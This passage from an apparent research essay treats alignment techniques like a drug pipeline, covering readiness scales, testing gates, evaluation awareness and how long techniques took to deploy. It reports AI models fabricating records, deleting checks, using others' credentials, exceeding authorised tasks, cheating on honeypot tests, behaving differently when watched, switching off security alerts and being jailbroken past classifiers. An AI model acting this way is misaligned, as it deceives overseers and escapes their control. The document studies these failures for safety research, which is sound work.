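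Fernandez, Stein and Lo's fund was meant to raise money from investors who wouldn't buy a stake in a single drug. In one simulation, a $5 billion fund bought 100 preclinical and 100 Phase I compounds and sold them when they reached Phase II. About 102 reached it within the fund's 7.5-year life, and shareholders earned an average of 8.9% a year. In another, a $15 billion fund bought 100 Phase II compounds. Nearly eight won approval in the same period, 21 more were sold in Phase III or review, and shareholders earned an average of 11.4% a year. In both simulations the fund fully repaid its safest bonds at least 99.9% of the time.

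These results depend on a transition matrix that looks optimistic. It implies that 20% of cancer drugs entering Phase I win approval, while the same paper cites an approval rate of 6.7% for cancer drugs since 2004. Part of the gap may come from counting compounds instead of drug–disease pairs, but Wong and colleagues' rate for lead indications in cancer was only 11.4%. Lower pass rates would reduce the returns by an amount that depends on the prices at which the fund could sell unfinished drugs. Fernandez and colleagues published their code so that others could test different assumptions.

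The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses legislation for the US Congress, uses a similar pipeline model in the other direction, to estimate how a change in expected profits or development costs alters the number of drugs entering each clinical stage, and then when and by how much the number of new drugs changes. The other models treat the number of entrants as the planner's choice, but in this model it depends on companies' incentives.

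Comparing these forecasts with what happened is harder than comparing their inputs with newer data. One forecast was that highly effective vaccines against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria were unlikely. Center for Policy Impact in Global Health's *Health and economic benefits of improving efficiencies in product development* (2024) reports that two malaria vaccines now exist. This doesn't clearly contradict the forecast, which was about highly effective vaccines, and a single event judged unlikely can still happen. *Analysis of the health product pipeline for poverty-related and neglected diseases* ran the model again on the 2019 pipeline, which shows how the forecast changes with new candidates but not whether it was right. A fairer test would follow the 538 original candidates and count how many launched, by product type. The prediction of 128 launches is large enough for a serious error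 to show up, provided the assumed funding arrived.

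## Defining stages and gates for alignment techniques

The formulas in the previous section require the probability of passing each gate. Alignment techniques have no agreed stages, so a modeller has to define some before counting how many techniques pass. The modeller also has to estimate how often a technique that passes a gate works.

### Readiness scales for AI

Several groups have adapted NASA's nine readiness levels to AI. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, rates technologies such as machine translation, facial recognition and self-driving cars on this scale. A system for one narrow, controlled task can reach a high level while a more general version is still at the research stage, so the report rates each technology separately at several degrees of generality.

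Their ratings predate the spread of general-purpose chatbots, but the method is useful for alignment techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would rate near the top of the scale for assistants, because developers already use it in the ones they sell. It would rate near the bottom for tasks whose results people can't judge, because nobody has shown that it works for them. A readiness level for an alignment technique therefore means little unless the assessor names the models and tasks it covers.

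*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines ten levels, from 0 to 9, for turning a machine-learning method into a product. Each level ends with a review, and the panel widens as the work advances. At Level 0 the head of the research team is the only reviewer, engineers from outside the team join at Level 3, and by Level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. Researchers hand the method over to product developers at Level 5, and Lavin and colleagues want that level to be hard to pass.

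They also require any change to a deployed version to go back to Level 7, where engineers integrate it with existing systems, or to an earlier level. This is stricter than Mankins's view that an upgrade doesn't inherit the level of the system it improves, because the rule applies to every changed component. Lavin and colleagues call their approach proven, but they support it with examples, such as a tool that helps pathologists find unusual brain tissue, and don't compare it with teams that worked without it.

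Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (August 2026, *RAIL*) reviewed about ten readiness scales for AI and merged three of them, including the two above, into one. The level on the merged scale depends mainly on whether the evidence comes from a laboratory, realistic conditions or actual operation. A known weakness, such as doubt about whether the developer may legally use the data, caps the level however good the experiments are. The review also describes Browne and colleagues' national security framework, under which a commercial product at TRL 9 can fall to the lowest level once assessors consider AI-specific risks.

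Some of these scales use the word "alignment" for something else. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) covers military systems and treats alignment with the commander's intent as one of five things a system needs. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) defines "Institutional Alignment Readiness", which measures whether an institution is prepared to run a system it receives. Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, ranks possible situations by how hard alignment turns out to be, so it is closer to the difficulty scales of Mankins and Bilbro than to readiness levels.

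There appears to be no published readiness scale for alignment techniques. *AGI Safety*, part of a textbook from the French Centre for AI Safety, comes closest. It puts most of the solutions it discusses at "very low" technology readiness levels, but doesn't give a level for each one. It also calls reinforcement learning from human feedback fragile, although developers already use it, so a technique can be widely used without being reliable.

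### An illustrative six-stage scale

The six stages below are an illustration, made up so that the pipeline model can be applied to alignment techniques, and no developer or standards body uses them. The last column gives the evidence a technique would need before leaving each stage.

| Stage | What researchers do | Evidence needed to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | Describe a method and the failure it should prevent | A written account of how it works, what it would cost and what result would refute it |
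| 2. Demonstration on small models | Test it on models that are cheap to train many times | The predicted improvement over the same model without the technique, reproduced by another team |
| 3. Demonstration on large models | Test it on models close to the current frontier | The predicted improvement on realistic tasks, at an acceptable cost and without making other behaviour worse |
| 4. Stress test | A separate team tries to make it fail | It survives deliberate attacks, and its effect doesn't depend on whether the model recognises the test |
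| 5. Pilot in a production model | A developer uses it in a released model and monitors the results | Behaviour in real use matches what the tests predicted |
| 6. Routine use across successive models | Developers use it by default | No further gate, but a new check for each model generation |

Much of this follows NASA's criteria for software. At level 2, NASA asks for a documented description of the application, its feasibility and its benefit, which is roughly what a proposal needs. From level 4 to level 8, test results must match predictions. A team that claims its technique halves how often a model gives false reports about its work would have to commit to that figure before the test. NASA also asks for the relevant environment to be defined at level 4, before anyone tests in it. For an alignment technique, this means stating which models, tools and tasks the claim covers.

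The move to large models corresponds to levels 5 and 6, where NASA asks for documented scaling requirements and then a demonstration on full-scale realistic problems. *AGI Safety* uses the term "alignment tax" for the extra effort, computing power and delay that a technique imposes. The tax matters at this gate because a developer may not adopt a technique that makes its model much worse or much later than a competitor's, even if the technique works.

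The stress test is harder for AI developers than for NASA because AI models, unlike spacecraft parts, can behave differently when they are being tested. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures in its models. These agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, deleted checks that were in their way and fabricated records without telling the user.

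Testers can also plant a fault and see whether the technique removes it. *AGI Safety* cites one such experiment, the "sleeper agents" study by Hubinger and colleagues, as evidence that current alignment techniques would fail to remove deception that a model had picked up during training. Testers know the right answer when they plant the fault themselves, but a fault that arises by accident may be harder or easier to find.

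For the pilot, a developer could borrow two methods from Lavin and colleagues. A technique for detecting bad behaviour can run in "shadow mode", alongside the real system without affecting it. A change to the model itself can go to a small share of users first. Both methods let the developer compare the product with and without the technique, which is the only direct way to tell what the technique contributes.

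Developers already collect much of the evidence for these later gates. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers experience with earlier Claude models, how people use the current one, attempts to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of training, and the model's ability to keep secrets or reason in ways that outsiders can't read. OpenAI uses the term *safety case*, which AINews describes as a documented argument, with evidence, that a system can operate within acceptable bounds of risk. But the argument in each of these documents is about a particular model, not the techniques that went into it.

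### Approving a technique and releasing a model

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how far apart those two decisions can be. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in testing than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

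Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also less prone than its predecessor to "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete, but that Jain found it difficult to balance persistence against staying within limits. A model that tries harder to get past obstacles will probably also get past some that its user meant to keep. The scale above therefore includes a check for whether a technique makes other behaviour worse, because training that fixes laziness could pass its own test and still cause a model to fail at release.

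In Cooper's terms, the outcome was closer to "recycle" than to "kill". OpenAI said it would look for the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the gate delayed it by about seven weeks. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models in September, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the incident behind that pause involved a different model.

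The decision gives little information about any single technique. OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra with many methods at once, and one of them may have worked well while another undid its effect. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that every method used in it works, either. Estimated pass rates would be too high if researchers counted each release as a success for every technique in the model, and too low if they counted each shelved model as a failure for all of them.

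It is also hard to tell whether the standard stays the same from one model to the next. The press accounts give no figure for the threshold that GPT-6.1 Astra missed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which he says gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. He thinks most of the decisions are good but wants to know what result would have changed them. Cooper's gates have criteria stated beforehand. Without such criteria, a change in the pass rate could come from the models, the standard or both.

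Outside tests can help if they measure the failures a gate is meant to catch. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the start-up Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring in only 0.8% of attempts across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model it tested. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. But OpenAI held back the earlier GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authority and misreporting its work, and a low rate of exploiting scoring gaps doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra has stopped doing either.

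### How many of the techniques that pass really work

Every gate rejects some techniques that work and passes some that don't. Suppose that 10% of proposed techniques work, and that a gate passes 90% of those and 30% of the rest (invented figures). Of 100 proposed techniques, the gate would pass nine that work and 27 that don't, so only 25% of the techniques it passed would work.

A second gate with the same error rates, which makes its mistakes independently, raises the share to 50%:

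| Independent gates passed | Working techniques left | Other techniques left | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 1 | 9 | 27 | 25% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 50% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 75% |
| 4 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 90% |

If each gate passes 90% of working techniques and 30% of non-working ones, it triples the ratio of working to non-working techniques. The ratio starts at 1 to 9 and reaches 9 to 1 after four gates, but by then the gates have also rejected about a third of the working techniques.

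When most proposed techniques don't work, reducing wrong passes raises the share of passing techniques that work much more than reducing wrong rejections does. If the first gate passed every working technique instead of 90%, that share would rise only from 25% to 27%. If it passed 10% of the techniques that don't work instead of 30%, the share would rise to 50%. Adding a second gate would also raise the share to 50%, but would reject more working techniques.

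A second gate helps less if the same thing misleads both. Suppose that in some share of cases it simply repeats the first gate's result, and in the others it gives an independent one:

| Cases in which the second gate repeats the first result | Working techniques left | Other techniques left | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 8.1 | 50% |
| A quarter | 8.3 | 12.8 | 39% |
| Half | 8.6 | 17.6 | 33% |
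| All | 9 | 27 | 25% |

If the second gate repeats the first gate's result in a quarter of cases, it loses more than two-fifths of its benefit. If it always repeats the result, it adds cost and delay and the developer learns nothing from it. This is the same problem as the common-cause failures in the previous section, except that it makes bad projects pass together rather than making projects fail together.

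Dung and Mai argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that developers increasingly rely on "defence in depth", in which several imperfect techniques protect the same model. This protection depends on the techniques failing under different conditions, so two techniques that each passed every gate could still protect a model little better than one alone.

The data used in a pipeline model would not reveal errors like these. In the first example, 36% of techniques pass the first gate and, if the errors are independent, 45% of those pass the second. A modeller would multiply these rates to get a success rate of about 16%, although only 8% of the original techniques both work and pass. In drug development, later trials expose many of the earlier mistakes by showing that a drug that looked promising in Phase II does not help patients.

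### No endpoint like survival

Drug trials can expose mistakes because they have an endpoint that everyone accepts. In a cancer trial, for example, researchers can count how many patients are alive after five years. The FDA's requirement for adequate data from two controlled trials works like a second gate, because two trials are less likely to both be wrong by chance.

An alignment technique is supposed to make a model pursue its developers' aims in situations that nobody has tested. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they measure proxies, such as how often the model reports its work truthfully or stays within its instructions in a set of scenarios. A model can improve on these proxies without becoming more likely to pursue its developers' aims in untested situations.

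*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on "honeypots", tasks that deliberately offer a way to cheat. The model cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. The few remaining cases at first looked like mistakes by the automatic grader because the model described its solutions so convincingly, but on closer reading it had misstated the numbers in its own code. It also cheated on a task that wasn't a honeypot but had a flaw in its scoring. peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5, although a gate that used only the honeypots would have recorded a threefold drop in cheating.

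### Models that recognise tests

The difference between the honeypots and the other task points to *evaluation awareness* as a source of error. This is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which may lead it to act differently in the test than in use. Drug trials have a similar problem, because patients may feel better simply from knowing that they are receiving a treatment, so researchers hide which patients get the drug. An AI developer can try to hide the test, but a capable model may still recognise it.

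Models' awareness of being tested has already affected results. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint post from the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that this awareness influenced alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. In the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic says the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Neo Research also found test awareness in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

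Counting such remarks misses awareness that a model doesn't put into words. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states. A second model scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tested model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the system card's finding that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

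cheema's objection is that the card gives almost no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% therefore can't be converted into an error rate for a gate. An awareness that made the model slightly more careful in two-fifths of its tests would be a minor problem, and one that hid serious misconduct in the same tests would make the results worthless.

The honeypots offer a rough measure of the effect. peralice added one line to the instructions of a single honeypot, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, and the earlier Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. If a gate required a rate below 10%, Fable 5.2 would pass only when told about the test. These results come from one environment and a couple of days' work, and telling a model that it is in a test isn't the same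 as letting it work that out itself.

Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes another experiment, in which researchers in India gave ten mostly older models a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The researchers worded the rules differently for each value, so part of the variation between values may come from the wording.

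Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on 3 November 2026, that compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Every model did worse in the test, which measured whether it respects warnings, than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' output included a suspicion of being in a test in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 23% of real ones.

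Hsu and Arnesen found that the models' guess about the purpose of the test mattered more than their awareness of being tested. When a model guessed correctly, it respected the warning 61% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it did so 23% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. The tests only approximately matched real cases, and six models are a small sample. Still, a gate based on this test could reject a technique that works in practice, while one based on peralice's honeypots could pass a technique that doesn't.

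Both errors are likely to recur from gate to gate. If a model recognises a developer's tests on a large model, it may recognise the stress test too, and then the second result partly repeats the first. Hiring another organisation to run the stress test removes some shared causes of error, such as the developer's wish to release the model on time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents outside tests as additional evidence for claims about safety measures. But an outside tester who builds an equally artificial scenario gets the same distorted behaviour. According to Infobae, OpenAI finds that even simulations made from real conversations can be recognisable as simulations because the simulated tools reply inconsistently.

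The pilot is the most independent gate because a model is unlikely to mistake real users and tools for a test. AINews reports that OpenAI has also found many kinds of misbehaviour that appear only in long sessions with realistic tools. But evidence from the pilot arrives only after the model is in use, when a failure can do harm. It also covers only the behaviour that monitoring detects, and Infobae recounts a case in which an OpenAI agent switched off security alerts because it took a user's request not to send Slack messages to include them.

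A stress test can reduce the problem by measuring the effect of awareness directly. cheema distinguishes awareness from *evaluation invariance*, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Testers can run the same scenario with and without an obvious sign that it is a test, as peralice did, and require the difference in behavior to be small. The scenario doesn't have to be so realistic that no model would suspect it, which matters because OpenAI reports that each generation of its models is better at telling tests from real use. But the version without the sign must still fool the model being tested. If the model suspects a test in both versions, the difference will be small even if awareness changes its behavior.

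## How long past alignment techniques took to reach deployed models

Nobody keeps a register of alignment techniques, so their histories have to be assembled from papers, company announcements and press reports. These sources show when a company made a technique public, which can be months after its researchers began using it. Here, a technique counts as deployed once a developer uses it on a model available to customers (stage 5 on the illustrative scale).

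### Classifiers trained on written rules

The best-documented case is Anthropic's defence against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to give out information it was trained to withhold. Developers write a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and have a language model generate many examples of both. They then train models called classifiers on these examples to tell the two apart. The classifiers check users' requests and the model's answers, and can stop an answer partway through.

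The public record starts in August 2024, when Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that invited testers would get access to an unreleased safety system and look for *universal jailbreaks*, which work on most questions in a field. The system was probably the classifier prototype, because *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty for universal jailbreaks on the same platform, HackerOne. The researchers had already had outside testers try classifiers that were only prompted, not trained, but they don't give a date for those tests.

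According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. None got all ten answers with a single jailbreak. One reported jailbreak appeared to succeed, but Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

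The prototype was too expensive to run and refused too many harmless questions, so the researchers built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, and the share that succeeded fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. However, the cheaper version had been through only automated tests, whereas people had spent two months attacking the prototype.

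Anthropic then opened a classifier-protected model to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. No participant got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier to beat than a real product, because a grading program immediately showed participants whether an answer counted and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

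*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Anthropic put the classifiers into production with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under a strict gate after the stress test, the classifiers would have gone back for more work, because one attacker had fully succeeded. Anthropic set a lower standard. It wrote that it expected people to find new jailbreaks, and it combined the classifiers with monitoring, a bounty programme and rapid retraining. Whether the technique passed stage 4 therefore depends on whether the gate applies to the classifiers alone or to the whole set of defences.

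The technique reached production nine months after its first public test in August 2024. How long the work had been going on before that test is unknown. The prototype was trained from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's best models, so the public history includes no stage on small models.

### Activation probes

An *activation probe* is a very small classifier that reads a model's internal states while the model runs. The model computes these states anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, credit the simplest kind, the linear probe, to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio. The Google DeepMind team wanted to use probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks.

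Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, which are common in real use, so the team designed new types that handled them better. These did about as well as a language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending a language model the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave fewer errors than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probes did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them. Even so, Google had deployed probes based on this work in Gemini by January 2026.

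Anthropic combined the two techniques in the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, says this figure came from "one month of deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, but the paper calls it a shadow deployment, so the system wasn't yet blocking anything. Dating the technique from the announcement alone would therefore put its first production use too early.

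The stress test was also limited evidence of the new system's robustness. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. If both were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the new system about one time in seven. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that drew near-complete answers to every question from an intermediate version, but expert testers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it.

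Both techniques guard against users who want to misuse a model. They do little to change the model's own goals, so they fit the definition of an alignment technique only loosely. They are also unusually easy to test, because harmful instructions are visible in the text and a company can pay people to try to get the model to produce them. A technique meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers has neither advantage and would probably take longer to reach deployment.

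### Eight techniques compared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the longest history. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used it to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Making 5,000 human comparisons took about five hours of work, worth about $36 at the US minimum wage. OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-2 in September 2019 and to larger models that summarised texts in September 2020. In January 2022 it made InstructGPT, a group of models trained this way, the default for developers who used its models.

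*Constitutional AI* also uses written principles, but to train the model itself. The model criticises and revises its own answers using those principles, and an AI system supplies much of the feedback that people would otherwise give. Anthropic published the method in December 2022 and released Claude three months later. In *deliberative alignment*, OpenAI teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI published the method in December 2024 and reported having used it on its o-series models, the first of which it had released in September.

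| Technique | First public record | First use on a released model | Months between | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | June 2017 | January 2022, InstructGPT | 55 | Whether the robots and games count as the start |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023, Claude | 3 | When internal use began |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | Before publication, o-series | 0 | When internal work began |
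| Classifiers trained from a constitution | August 2024 | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | 9 | Whether the system tested in August was the prototype |
| Activation probes against misuse | 2025 | By January 2026, Gemini | At most 12 | Exact release date; the basic method dates from 2016 |
| Interpretability in pre-release audits | No clear start | By 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Unknown | Many methods with separate origins |
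| Debate | May 2018 | None known by November 2025 | 90 so far | Unpublished use inside companies |
| Weak-to-strong training | December 2023 | None known by November 2025 | 23 so far | Unpublished use inside companies |

The five techniques with both a starting date and a deployment date took a median of nine months to reach deployed models, with a range of zero to 55 months, assuming the probes took the full 12. Counting the probes from 2016 would leave the median unchanged but raise the longest time to more than nine years. NASA's interviewees also had difficulty choosing a starting date.

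There is even less data on how long individual stages took. Human feedback took 27 months to get from games to a small language model, 12 more to reach larger models and another 16 to reach a product. The only dated interval for the classifiers is the nine months from stress test to production, and InstructGPT had no separate stress test to compare with it. With at most one observation per stage, medians would be meaningless.

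### Why the later techniques look faster

Every technique after human feedback took a year or less to reach deployed models. One of several possible explanations is that developers have become quicker at adopting alignment techniques.

One reason the later techniques reached deployment faster is that the same company invented and deployed each of them. Anthropic's classifier team could run its system on Anthropic's traffic and launch it with Anthropic's next model, without transferring a budget or persuading an outside customer. Human feedback also came from companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, but neither had a language model to sell in 2017. Part of its 55 months was spent waiting for a suitable product, much as terrain-relative navigation had to wait for a Mars mission.

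Anthropic also had a deadline for the classifiers, because its own policy required stronger safeguards before it released a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic foresaw that its next models might need these safeguards, and it launched Claude Opus 4 with them before it had determined whether that model needed them. Developers have less reason to hurry with a technique that nobody needs by a certain date.

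Companies can also publish late. Anthropic was probably testing its prototype five months before the paper came out, and OpenAI was already selling its models when it described deliberative alignment. For techniques like these, the interval between publication and release mostly reflects when the company chose to publish, and development took longer than that interval by an unknown amount.

Finally, a list of deployed techniques can include only those that have had time to be deployed. Suppose researchers propose four techniques at the start of every year, which take one, two, four and eight years to reach a product. By the end of 2026, all four from 2017 have reached products, with a median time of three years. Only the two fastest from 2024 have done so, with a median of a year and a half. The later group looks twice as fast even though its techniques take just as long. This form of survivor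 bias disappears as the group gets older, and it could account for much of the difference in the table.

### Techniques that haven't arrived yet

In *debate*, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so a person can judge answers they couldn't have worked out alone. *Weak-to-strong training*, which OpenAI published in December 2023, trains a powerful model on the judgements of a weaker one, as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

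Debate and weak-to-strong training were still active research topics at the end of 2025. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a new debate protocol co-written by Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors, and a sketch of how debate might support a safety case. It also lists a paper that combines the two. None of this work is evidence that a developer routinely uses either technique, though a company could be using one without having said so.

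Treating the two as failures would be wrong, because either might still succeed. Leaving them out would also be wrong, because they have already taken longer than several of the techniques that did succeed. Statisticians call such cases *censored* and use them for as long as they have been observed. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, moves forward in time and stops whenever a technique is deployed. At each stop it multiplies the share not yet deployed by the fraction of the techniques still under observation that didn't arrive at that moment. Applied to the seven dated techniques, with the probes at 12 months, it gives:

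| Months since first public record | Techniques still under observation | Deployed at this point | Share not yet deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 71% |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 57% |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 43% |
| 55 | 2 | 1 | 21% |

Weak-to-strong training counts in the first four rows but not the last because its observation ends at 23 months. The median time rises from nine months to 12, when the share not yet deployed first falls below half. The final 21% is based on only two techniques, debate and human feedback, and is very weak evidence about what happens after the first few years.

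The method correctly handles techniques that haven't been deployed yet, but it doesn't adjust for how the seven techniques were chosen. They were chosen because they are well known, and most are well known because a company deployed them. Adding 30 obscure techniques that went undeployed for at least a year would lower the share deployed within 12 months from 57% to 11%.

Abandoned techniques need separate treatment because they are no longer waiting to be deployed, but it's often hard to tell when a technique has been abandoned. For example, the review lists a report in which a Google DeepMind team gave negative results for *sparse autoencoders*, a tool for breaking a model's internal states into parts that people can interpret, and announced that it was giving the work lower priority. Other teams can continue the work, so in Cooper's terms the decision is closer to a hold than a kill.

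### How many techniques entered the pipeline

Calculating a transition probability requires knowing how many techniques started. The yearly shallow reviews come closest to providing that number. The 2025 edition sorted technical AI safety research from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025 into about 70 agendas.

The six techniques in the table that have reached released models equal 9% of the number of agendas in the review. An agenda is not always one technique, so this is not a success rate, and its similarity to a drug's likelihood of approval is a coincidence. According to the review's *Methodology* page, an agenda can be a group of similar methods, a shared aim or the circle around a particular researcher. Some agendas produce tests or theory that would never go into a model. One agenda, "iterative alignment", covers the ordinary work of adjusting a model's outputs after its initial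 training. It employs more than 500 people by the review's estimate, and would include human feedback and many of its variants.

The two counts also differ in scope and period. The review is meant to exclude work on misuse, which the classifiers and probes address, though it lists the classifier paper among Anthropic's outputs. The deployed techniques date back to 2017, while the 70 agendas are from a single year. Most of the agendas active in 2017 are not among the 70, and most of those active in 2025 haven't had time to succeed.

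Comparing one year's review with the next doesn't solve this. The 2025 review contains about 800 links, against about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Its compilers estimate the field's growth at about 20% a year, which would have taken 300 links to only 360, so most of the increase must come from a more thorough search. They spent about two hours on each entry, compared with about one for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). They also reorganised the categories, split and merged agendas, and warned that their classification was specific to the year. An agenda missing from a later review may have been abandoned, renamed or absorbed into another.

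The review has a "graveyard" of inactive work, which is the nearest thing to a record of attrition. In 2025 it had two entries, half of Meta's FAIR laboratory and the science of evaluations. Two out of about 70 would be an annual loss of 3%, which is implausibly low for early research, presumably because people seldom announce that they have given up. The review's entries aren't fully reliable either. A commenter from the company AE Studio pointed out that three of its listed outputs had invented titles, although the links led to real work, and that a listed critique didn't exist.

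Nobody can compute a transition probability for alignment techniques from the public record, but a researcher could start collecting the data by making a fixed list of the techniques named in one year's papers and checking each one against developers' model reports every year. The first useful figures for the early stages might take two or three years, and a figure for the whole path would take longer. The researcher would have to include techniques that companies develop in private, or the rate would describe only published ones.

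### Wentworth's 18 months

A much-discussed estimate avoids these problems because it is narrower. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth (johnswentworth), an independent alignment researcher, estimated that for whatever the best current idea is, it would take about 18 months to "implement it, do some basic tests, and deploy it". He thought it would really take less than six months, and added the rest because people underestimate how long projects take.

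He used the figure to argue that forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive rarely matter for choosing research. If it is more than 18 months away, he said, researchers should work on understanding the problem better, whether it is ten years away or a hundred. When a commenter asked whether he would think differently if deployment took five years, he answered that the difference between ten and a hundred years would then matter a little.

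The estimate was based on how long fairly complicated software projects generally take, not on any alignment technique, but the dates since then are compatible with it. The classifiers took nine months to go from their first public test to production, which is between his figures of six and 18 months. Human feedback took 16 months to go from summarising texts to InstructGPT. Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment look faster, but their intervals depend on when the companies published.

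Human feedback took 55 months in total, but this doesn't contradict his estimate, because the estimate starts with an idea that is ready to implement. It covers roughly stages 3 to 5 of the illustrative scale, with "basic tests" in place of a serious stress test. He also held that a competent team takes longer than 18 months only when it runs into unsolved research problems. That makes the estimate hard to disprove, since any longer project can be attributed to research. Planners also can't use it without separately estimating how long the research will take and how likely it is to succeed.

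Commenters questioned the conclusion more than the number. One argued that some lines of research, such as defining what an agent is, become useful only after long work, so their value depends on how much time is left. Wentworth replied that useful foundational work solves problems that many approaches share, and so brings benefits along the way. The history of probes partly supports both views. The basic method existed for about nine years before Google used it against misuse in Gemini, but much of the work was already done when it was needed.

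In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak argues that progress in alignment will come from repeated experiments on how to turn more computing power into models that follow instructions, tell the truth and can be monitored, rather than from one clever idea. The classifiers developed in this way. The prototype was robust but impractical, the next version was practical but someone broke it, and the version with probes was cheaper to run and seems to be harder to break. If most techniques change this much before deployment, a forecaster has to decide which version marks the start of the transition and which marks the end.

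## When new models undo earlier validation

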